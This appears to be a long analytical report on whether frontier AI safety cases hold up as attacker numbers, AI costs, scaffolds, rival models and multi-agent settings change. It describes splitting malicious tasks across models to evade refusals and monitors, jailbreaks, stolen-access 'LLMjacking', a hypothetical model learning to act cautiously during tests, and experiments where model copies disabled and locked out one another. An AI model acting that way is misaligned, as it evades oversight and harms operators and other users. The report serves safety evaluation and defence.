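All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the assistant and 0.2% with it. The uplift is then 20 × (0.002 − 0.001) × D = 0.02D, or one additional success every 50 years on average. The developer's limit is 0.05D, or one every 20 years, so the case passes comfortably.

The table changes one fact about the world at a time. The assistant and its safeguards stay the same, and D always means the original damage per success.

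| What happens | Calculation | Uplift | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 × 0.001 × D | 0.02D | Yes |
| Attempts triple, with or without the assistant | 60 × 0.001 × D | 0.06D | No |
| Attempts triple because of the assistant | (60 × 0.002 − 20 × 0.001) × D | 0.10D | No |
| A rival model lifts the chance without the assistant to 0.2% | 20 × 0 × D | 0 | Yes |
| The same, but using both models gives a 0.35% chance | 20 × 0.0015 × D | 0.03D | Yes |
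| Public defences halve the damage per success | 20 × 0.001 × D/2 | 0.01D | Yes |

The case fails at 50 attempts a year, two and a half times the number the developer assumed. No test of the assistant would reveal this. Continued red-teaming updates E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards, but a and D keep the values the experts gave until somebody asks the experts again.

If the developer assumes 60 attempts from the start, the assistant fails immediately, although the true number may be 20. The paper warns that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer that wants to keep the estimate of 20 could instead publish the figure of 50 next to it and explain how it would detect a rise in the number.

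Better public defences can raise the uplift. Suppose that online libraries take down some hazardous material, which halves the unaided chance of success to 0.05%, but the assistant can still provide the material, so the chance with its help stays at 0.2%. The uplift rises from 0.02D to 0.03D. The total risk with the assistant deployed is still 0.04D, but more of it now comes from the assistant.

### Whether attempts and attackers stay the same

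There is no public count of attempts like those in the AISI example. Hacking is the nearest substitute, because security firms and AI developers regularly publish what they find. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. It has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The number of entries roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and an increase of that size is enough to exceed the limit in the invented example.

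As the compilers say, these are counts of published reports, and interest in the subject has grown too. Only 57 of the 289 entries are supported by two or more independent publishers. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) compares polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with the pollster Ipsos in June and September 2026, and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short time, and polls of individuals will miss most attacks on companies, but they don't depend on what journalists and security firms choose to write up. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other firms warned that AI attacks were about to scale up (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*), but this is a forecast, and it concerns hacking. Given this evidence, a constant number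 of attempts is a poor default assumption for cyberattacks. The evidence doesn't settle whether it is also a poor one for biological attacks.

The list gives a second reason for doubt. It also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. In all 27 cases from 2024, the AI only assisted people. It did some of the attack work itself, alone or semi-autonomously, in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and in 79 of 177 so far in 2026. The safeguards calculation measures effort by the time a person puts in, which is a poor measure of a project's progress if AI agents do the work while the person sleeps.

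The attacker is not always a novice either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. One, linked to Iran, used Anthropic's Claude models to help target US naval forces, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026). Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common such attackers are. Other attackers are novices, such as one who built malware, according to a March 2025 entry in *AI Hacking Incidents*.

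The example safety case deals with skilled attackers through a separate claim that the assistant could push risk above the limit only by helping novices. Experts support this claim by interpreting tests of the model's abilities. The claim needs more support, because a few capable attackers can add more risk than many weak ones. Suppose that well-funded groups make five attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success unaided and 6% with the assistant. The help is marginal for such a group, raising its chance of success by a fifth. But the uplift is 5 × 0.01 × D = 0.05D, which uses up the entire limit even without counting novices.

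### When a rival model changes the baseline

In the worked example, a rival's release reduced the uplift to zero, while the risk without the assistant doubled from 0.02D to 0.04D. A developer could truthfully report that its product had become harmless by this measure, even though the world had become more dangerous.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other available systems and methods already pose, so it always depends on what else is available. Suppose two developers' assistants each give a 0.2% chance of success. If either developer withdraws its assistant, people use the other, so each can show that its own marginal risk is zero. If both withdraw, the chance falls back to 0.1% and the yearly risk halves. Both calculations are correct, but neither developer's marginal risk includes the 0.02D that the two products add together. This matters in practice because some developers'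 safety frameworks let them consider rivals' releases when they decide on safeguards.

The zero also depends on people using only one of the two assistants. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the people behind such operations may use different AI models at different points in their work. If each model supplies a step that the other refuses or gets wrong, the two together are more useful than either alone, as in the row of the table where the uplift is 0.03D. A red team that tests one assistant without access to the other will not find this. In the AISI example, testers have access to other models, but they use them to get past the safeguards, and the experts still have to estimate what an attacker could achieve with both.

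Anyone estimating p_none therefore first has to settle what "no assistant" means. The paper defines it only as no AI assistant deployed, which could mean a world without this particular assistant or a world without any. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) come close to the second reading. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what *conventional tools* already enable, and they want developers to measure it in studies with human participants. Under this definition, the rival's release leaves the example's baseline at 0.1% and its uplift at 0.02D.

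Both baselines are valid, because they answer different questions. To learn whether withholding its model would help, a developer needs a baseline that includes the rival. A government that wants to know how much danger AI models create needs the baseline of conventional tools. A safety case that gives only the marginal figure hides the doubling, and one that gives only the figure measured against conventional tools cannot show that withdrawal would be useless. Reporting both figures and the total risk prevents most of the confusion.

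### Account bans and identity checks

A banned user has to spend time getting another account. In the AISI example, the developer tests bans separately from the other safeguards and adds this delay to the time needed to evade the safeguards. Identity checks make the delay longer, but the red team has to obey the law, so it cannot pass a check with somebody else's documents as a real attacker might. Experts therefore adjust the result for illegal methods, which makes the figure for bans partly a guess about criminal markets.

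In the earlier illustration, evading the safeguards took 30 days. Suppose the attacker was banned ten times and needed three days to get a new account after each ban. If a seller of verified accounts can supply a new one within an hour, the same ten bans delay the attacker by at most ten hours. The monitoring works as well as before and the developer bans accounts just as quickly, but almost all of the protection is gone because it depended on accounts being hard to get, which the developer does not control.

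Two sources describe ways that bans can fail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, came back after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists at least three cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen access to someone else's AI service. Banning such an account cuts off the victim, and an identity check would verify the victim without detecting the criminal. These sources don't show how long a ban delays attackers on average, because operations that gave up after a ban would rarely appear in them.

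Some banned users can run a model at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several general benchmarks. A company can't ban people from using a model on their own computers, or repair its safeguards once they have a copy. General benchmarks are only a rough guide to any one dangerous skill, and developers of open models can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Still, a developer whose case relies on bans should assume that within about a year, banned users may be able to get the same capability elsewhere. If so, the case will appear stronger, because p_none will have risen and the uplift will have shrunk.

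### What $30,000 buys

The $30,000 budget only describes the attacker, and money does not appear in the formulas. That description affects the experts' estimates and the resources the red team receives. The same figure can describe a very different attacker years later.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost at which an AI model can reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. This cost has fallen about 13-fold per year on average. For example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At the average rate, AI work that cost $30,000 in May 2025, when the example safety case appeared, would cost about $500 now, in December 2026, and $30,000 would now buy work that would have cost around $1.7 million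 then.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a fall of five- to tenfold per year. At fivefold, the $30,000 of AI work would still have dropped to about $2,300. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows over time. When models first reach a level of performance, its cost falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold per year. Two years later it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. A developer usually writes a safety case when its model has just reached a new level, so the budget assumption goes out of date fastest in the months right after release.

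Benchmark prices are an imperfect proxy for the real cost of AI work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and a novice has other expenses too. If half of the $30,000 goes on AI and half on equipment and materials, the attempt would still cost $15,000 even if the AI became free. Physical costs like these limit how far cheaper AI can lower the total cost of a biological project. A fraud or a hacking campaign has few of them, so almost the whole cost can fall. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers increasingly worry about cheaper and more efficient models, not only those at the frontier. The misuse Anthropic reported in September fits this concern. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), all of it involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved its more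 powerful Fable or Mythos class, though Claude Fable was available for only part of the period.

Cheaper AI could change several values in the formula at once. More people can afford to try, which raises a. They can get more help from other models, which raises p_none and perhaps p_post. They can also have an AI search for jailbreaks around the clock, which lowers E(r). The developer's continued testing will detect this last effect, provided that the red team's tools stay as good as those on the market. The experts have to re-estimate the other values, and the example sets no date for that.

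### One month to respond

The developer in the example promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of discovering that the risk will exceed the limit. It can improve the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant. The paper calls the one-month deadline arbitrary but checks it with a simulation.

In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and then advance as fast as they would without safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk climbs and then settles at a higher level. With the paper's example parameters, the risk takes three months to pass the limit. If responding takes one month, that leaves two months to notice the problem.

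The delay exists because novices are slow. If AI labour made every step of an attempt four times faster, the three months would shrink to about three weeks. The developer could then discover the jailbreak on the first day, keep its promise and still be over the limit for a week. Even a threefold speed-up would leave no slack. The first assumption on the list would also start to fail, because an attempt that used to take seven weeks would take 12 days. This is less than the two-week minimum, so the calculation would no longer count it as an attempt.

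AI is unlikely to make every step four times as fast, especially in a laboratory, where it cannot speed up deliveries and experiments. If only half of the delay became four times as fast, the limit would still be almost eight weeks away. For the delay to fall to one month, nearly 90% of it would have to speed up fourfold. To judge how worried it should be, a developer needs to estimate how much of an attempt consists of reading, planning and troubleshooting, and how much consists of physical work that AI cannot speed up.

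For hacking, the physical share is close to zero. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research from around that summer's Black Hat security conference, which found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing known methods. The safeguards case leaves open whether its argument works for harms that take only a few days, so a cyber case would need a new simulation before making the same one-month promise.

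The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when, which is implausible for a jailbreak that becomes public. If the chance of success without any safeguards in the worked example is 0.5%, then when the safeguards fail, the uplift climbs from 0.02D towards 20 × 0.004 × D = 0.08D and crosses the limit of 0.05D halfway up. If the news also triples the number of attempts, the extra 40 attempts a year happen only because of the assistant, so the uplift climbs towards (60 × 0.005 − 20 × 0.001) × D = 0.28D and crosses the limit much earlier.

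Private jailbreaks cause the opposite problem, because they attract no crowd but can stay hidden. Attackers start making progress when they find the jailbreak, but the developer's month starts only when it identifies the risk. If the red team needs ten weeks to find the same jailbreak, the limit is only three weeks away when that month begins, even without help from AI labour. For the risk that the safeguards disappear in some other way, the case relies on written policies and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. This leaves out a mistake by the developer's own staff.

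Restricting access is the last resort in all of these situations, and the paper assumes the developer can always do it in time. It suggests rehearsing the response before release. A rehearsal would show whether a month is realistic for the engineers, but customers who have built their work around the assistant would also need to take part, because their objections are a likely reason for delay.

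## Tools added after release: testing an inability argument

A developer making an inability argument claims that its model lacks the skills to cause unacceptable harm. If the model can't help an attacker, the developer doesn't need account bans or quick repairs. Google DeepMind used this type of argument in its scheming case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, even with every safeguard switched off. The evidence comes from tests with particular tools, but users can add others for as long as they have the model.

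### The cyber template, step by step

1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. It tests the model only on the conventional kind. For novel attacks, it promises to watch for them, to revise the case if any appear and to take the model offline in an emergency.
2. It draws up risk models for conventional attacks. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer covers at least the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
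3. It chooses proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
4. It sets a limit on the score by finding out how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years' experience.
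5. It tests the model in several settings. The model may work alone, work with a person who gives hints, or help volunteers.
6. If the scores stay below the limit, and if the testers brought out the model's full ability, the developer concludes that the model adds no unacceptable risk from that attack.

Goemans and colleagues use "uplift" to mean the rise from one skill level to the next, which is narrower than the difference in risk that AISI calculates in its safeguards example.

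The conclusion depends on four facts about the world outside the test:

| Background assumption | Where it enters | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' tools are no better than the testers' | Steps 5 and 6 | Testers follow public leaderboards and online communities; a strict limit allows for what they miss |
| Attackers spend no more than the test allowed | Step 5 | A fixed description: a non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks |
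| Attackers have the skill the developer expects | Steps 2 and 4 | Expert opinion, and experiments with people |
| Targets stay as well defended as they were | Steps 2 to 4 | A general promise to revise the case if the threats change |

The assumption about targets is the easiest to miss, because part of it is in a definition. Goemans and colleagues define "hardened" infrastructure as infrastructure whose owners *continuously* update its defences.

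The template also lets testers put less effort into bringing out a model's abilities when the attacker is unsophisticated. This was reasonable while a good scaffold took skill to build, but a novice can now download one. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were combining "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that security professionals had built to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

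The NCSC added that these attacks exploit familiar weaknesses and that the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability. But the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. A test that measures only whether a non-expert has reached apprentice level could therefore miss the harm, because the same people may attack more often. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a topic for further research.

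### How a model gains ability without retraining

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, but additions made after release can let it do more without changing its weights. A scaffold runs the commands that the model writes and shows it the results, so the model can correct a mistake that would have ended a single attempt. Memory carries findings from one stage of a job to the next. When a job involves more text than the model can take in, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary. More running time allows more attempts, and a better prompt can supply a worked example or tell the model to reason in steps. Some scaffolds also have many copies of a model work together.

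These gains were already large in 2023. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured them in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an improvement lifts a model trained with compute C to a score that would otherwise require training compute C′, the gain is C′/C. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and required no training, although each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce. Other improvements required further training, typically using less than 1% of the original training compute. One of these was teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, which gave a gain above 20 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics.

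Davidson and colleagues took their estimates from other papers and don't have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on hacking. They imagined an attacker with an open model, an existing scaffold and eight hours on a high-end AI chip, but no help from a stronger model or outside information. The attacker could run the agent more times, allow it more steps per attempt, have it rewrite its prompt after a failure, have it redesign its workflow, or train the model on its successes. Only the last of these five methods changes the model's weights. Within this budget, performance on a capture-the-flag test rose by more than 40% relative to the starting score.

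The test consisted of 36 tasks from a competition for high school students, so the result doesn't show that a weak model became a dangerous hacker. It is more worrying for what it suggests about the usual tests. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including those OpenAI published for o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that none had tried rewriting prompts, redesigning the workflow or training on successful attempts.

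Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns running time, which evaluators usually limit by capping the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with caps 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores kept rising beyond the usual caps on several benchmarks, including those for hacking and mathematics, and newer models generally scored higher when the caps were large. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and call their results a lower bound.

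AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect on hacking tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra running time helps most when an agent can check its own work, and a hacker usually knows whether a break-in has succeeded.

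Most attackers could afford the larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The template's non-expert, with $1,000 to spend, could afford about a hundred average runs. A developer that caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens therefore tests for an attacker much poorer than the one in its own safety case. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a risk threshold.

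Tools can have an even larger effect. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by their ability to find software flaws and to attack a realistic company network without supporting software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while the leader, Claude Mythos, scored 80. When Booz Allen connected Sonnet 5 to an attack harness, a scaffold with hacking tools, it rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen published its ranking alongside a product that defends against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, its result points in the same direction as that of AISI, which has nothing to sell.

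### A 20-step example

Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12%. The developer has set its limit at 25%, so the model seems to pass comfortably. Then somebody builds a better scaffold that raises the reliability of each step to 97%, and the chance of completing the attack becomes 54%. (All these figures are invented.)

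| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 93.3% | 25% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model reaches the limit at a per-step reliability of 93.3%, little more than three points above the 90% measured in testing. A fairly crude scaffold could raise reliability by that much. If it checks each step, detects 78% of the failures and lets the model retry once, per-step reliability rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.78 × 0.90, or 97%.

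An attacker may not need the better scaffold. At a 12% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts have a more than 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the attacker gets ten attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues point out that someone studying a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, while a login page may lock the account after several wrong guesses. Defenders who notice failed attempts can therefore do a lot to keep an inability finding true, even though the finding doesn't mention them.

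The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which isn't true of real attacks. Suppose the model is 97% reliable on each of 19 steps but completes the last only 20% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 11%, almost the same as before. But even perfect performance on the other 19 steps would raise that chance only to 20%, still under the limit. Two models with nearly identical scores can therefore differ greatly in how much improvement would make them dangerous. A developer that wants to rely on an inability argument should report where the model gets stuck and which tools it tried at that step.

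AISI has a real test of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, with no sign of leveling off. The invented scaffold would raise the chance of completing all 32 steps from 3% to 38%.

### When the weights change too

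Developers today mostly train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the same weights that the evaluators examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), considers what would happen if the weights were not frozen. It describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that six months after release people are using a model that nobody tested.

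CodeBot might learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might start to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate. It might also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Fewer refusals would weaken a safeguard argument but not an inability argument, which already assumes that CodeBot refuses nothing. New knowledge of exploits would directly undermine the inability argument, and caution during tests could hide that knowledge from anyone who repeated them.

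What a model learns in its weights is also harder to undo than what it keeps in memory. A developer can delete a document containing harmful information from a model's memory, but AIGI says there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

It suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version, re-evaluating it automatically if it passes that limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. Developers could also keep the parts of a model that learn separate from those that hold its safety behaviour, and regulators could monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. None of these ideas is fully developed. The 20-step example suggests that a drift limit would be hard to set, since a gain of a few points per step is enough to reverse the finding. If the model is tested constantly and learns from everything, it may also learn to pass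 the tests.

In January 2026 AIGI wrote that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably still some way off. Until it arrives, a developer can deal with most of the problem by limiting its safety case to one fixed set of weights, so that any update requires a new case.

### Tests that the best models now pass

An inability argument needs tests that the model fails, and in cybersecurity these are running out. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

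GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That cost is about a sixth of what the template's non-expert can spend. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. If a model can make the tools it lacks, giving it only a few in testing does not limit its abilities in the way the developer of an inability case might suppose.

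The result is limited because no security team was watching the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the models. But an inability argument should be tested with safeguards off. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which nobody could seriously argue that they lack the skills.

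Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the security company's simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting weaknesses, so neither set of challenges can measure further improvement. On a harder set that uses real software and hardware, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. Its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, so evasion could be one of the steps that limit an attack. This fits with the NCSC's finding that current attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier.

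Tests can also be too hard to be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its failure gave no indication that a successor would solve the range every time. A developer would face the same problem when adding new tools to an existing model. Counting completed steps, rather than recording only pass or fail, would give some idea of how close the model was to solving the range.

### Margins, better tools and retesting

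One response is to add a safety margin, like the buffer in the chatbot example. Davidson and colleagues also propose one, and the strict limits in the template serve the same purpose. The difficulty is choosing how large the margin should be.

AISI's own forecasts went out of date within months. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI reports that leaving out any one model moved the second estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A safety margin for one year of progress would be a factor of 2.8 in task length at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. These rates describe progress across successive models, but the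 model that went from 40-minute to four-hour tasks gained a factor of six from a larger token budget alone, which is more than either margin.

Margins are more dependable for abilities that stop improving as the computing budget grows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which extra computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A developer could adopt the rule of claiming inability only if the model's score has levelled off below the limit. A score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower bound on the model's ability. On many cyber tests, this rule would prevent developers from claiming inability for the newest models.

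Testers can also use the best tools they can find. This would have caught the jump that Booz Allen saw in Sonnet 5, and it is affordable at around $10 a run, although a full evaluation needs many runs. In one series of tests, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI lists those tests among several security incidents, so realistic testing carries risks. Testers are also limited to the tools they can find at the time, and attackers have little reason to publish theirs. Using the best available tools therefore works well for correcting underestimates at release, but poorly for anticipating what people build afterwards.

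To cover that later period, a developer can retest the same weights with the latest scaffolds and budgets and check the result against the old limit. This remains very useful for cheaper models, because a test that the strongest models have saturated can still detect improvement in a weaker one. The strongest models will score 100% again on a saturated benchmark, and they may soon saturate new tests too. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

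The developer also has to act on the results of a retest. The template includes a plan for taking the model offline, but Goemans and colleagues admit that developers have strong incentives not to do so. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, so before release it has to anticipate the tools that other people will build over the following years.

Developers of the strongest models could still argue, more narrowly, that their models cannot break into fully hardened systems, since Irregular did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against any. How much safety this provides depends on how many systems are hardened. The NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, so many victims had not followed it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large software companies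 now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. An update protects only the organisations that install it, so the same model with the same tools could be harmless to one company and dangerous to another that is a month behind on its updates.

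## Other AI systems around the model

Each safety case examined so far covers one model. Other AI systems appear only as tools for an attacker or checks on the model's work. The cases therefore assume that harm can be traced to one model, that copies of a model fail independently, that other agents do not give the model hostile or misleading input, and that AI systems do not act together unless someone tells them to. Experiments and incidents since 2024 cast doubt on all four assumptions.

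### Harm that no single model causes

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, ran the first clear test of the view that a model's safety can be assessed in isolation. Many malicious tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but malicious part. An attacker can complete such a task without a jailbreak by giving the hard part to a frontier model, which would refuse the malicious part, and the malicious part to a weaker open model, which lacks the skill for the hard part.

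In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming questions with three possible flaws for each, which made 300 tasks. A frontier model wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and an open model then edited the program to add it. The researchers paired three Claude 3 models with five open models. They also had each model do the whole task alone, both in one go and in the same two steps, to check that any gain came from combining models and not just from splitting the work.

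| Open model | Best success rate alone | Best success rate with a Claude 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

No Claude model completed more than 3% of the tasks alone, and Opus completed none. The gain from pairing varied a lot, and two of the open models already completed about a quarter of the tasks alone. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the 12,000 outputs because security professionals would have cost too much. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could explain the smaller differences. The researchers also found large gains for hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images. Success tended to rise as either model in the pair improved, so they expect the problem to grow.

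This result is a problem for both main types of argument. The developer of Llama 2 70B could have made an inability argument, since its model almost always failed. Anthropic could have made a safeguard argument, since its models nearly always refused. Both arguments would have been sound, but an attacker with both models would still have succeeded 43% of the time. AISI's safeguards calculation would also miss this attack, because the red team measures the time needed to get answers to *harmful* requests. A request for a clean program is not harmful, so the safeguards would not slow the attacker down.

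Attackers have since done something similar with copies of one model. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. All the subtasks passed through Anthropic, and its monitoring still failed to connect them. Anderson also cites experiments by Makins et al. in which monitors that watched agents one at a time failed against attacks divided in this way. If attackers send the subtasks to different companies, no company can see all of them.

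Jones and colleagues want red teams to test combinations of models for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could be dangerous in combination with it. They tested only 15 pairs, and a developer could easily test its model with the best few open ones. The developer would still have to decide what to do about a bad result. Refusing all the harmless requests that could help an attacker would make the model nearly useless to programmers, so some of this risk will remain, and the safety case should estimate it.

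### Misleading and hostile agents

An agent that works among other agents gets much of its information from them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether Claude models notice a liar. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A developer that tests a model only with honest sources will miss this weakness.

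The listener in the first experiment needed to trust a lone liar less, but making agents more suspicious is not a complete answer, because agents can also trust a lone dissenter too little. Groups of four agents had this problem in a second experiment, where they had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of cases and groups of other models in only 17–36%.

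Agents can also become hostile without an attacker, and testing a single copy of a model may give no reason to expect it. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. In all the models it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and ran software that repeatedly shut down one another's work. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs with a truce, although copies of the Mythos models often locked the other copies out first.

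*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied everyday tasks in which several simulated users share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a team leader and stating priorities helped with the shared budget. Stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with food orders. These fixes are easy to make, but they were specific to the task, so a developer can't assume that a fix tested in one setting will work in another. The developer should at least state whose instructions its agents will follow when two users disagree.

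### 1,000 copies with the same fault

Copies of a model have the same weights and often the same prompt and tools, so they tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a new branch of code the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but still to behave more alike than people would.

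An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a serious failure. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%

If the 1,000 copies fail independently, the company would see a failure about every 100 days, nearly always in a single copy. Two or more copies would fail on the same day only about once in 55 years. If the copies instead share the fault and whatever triggers it reaches all of them, the chance of any failure falls to 1 in 100,000 per day, or once in 274 years on average, but all 1,000 copies fail together.

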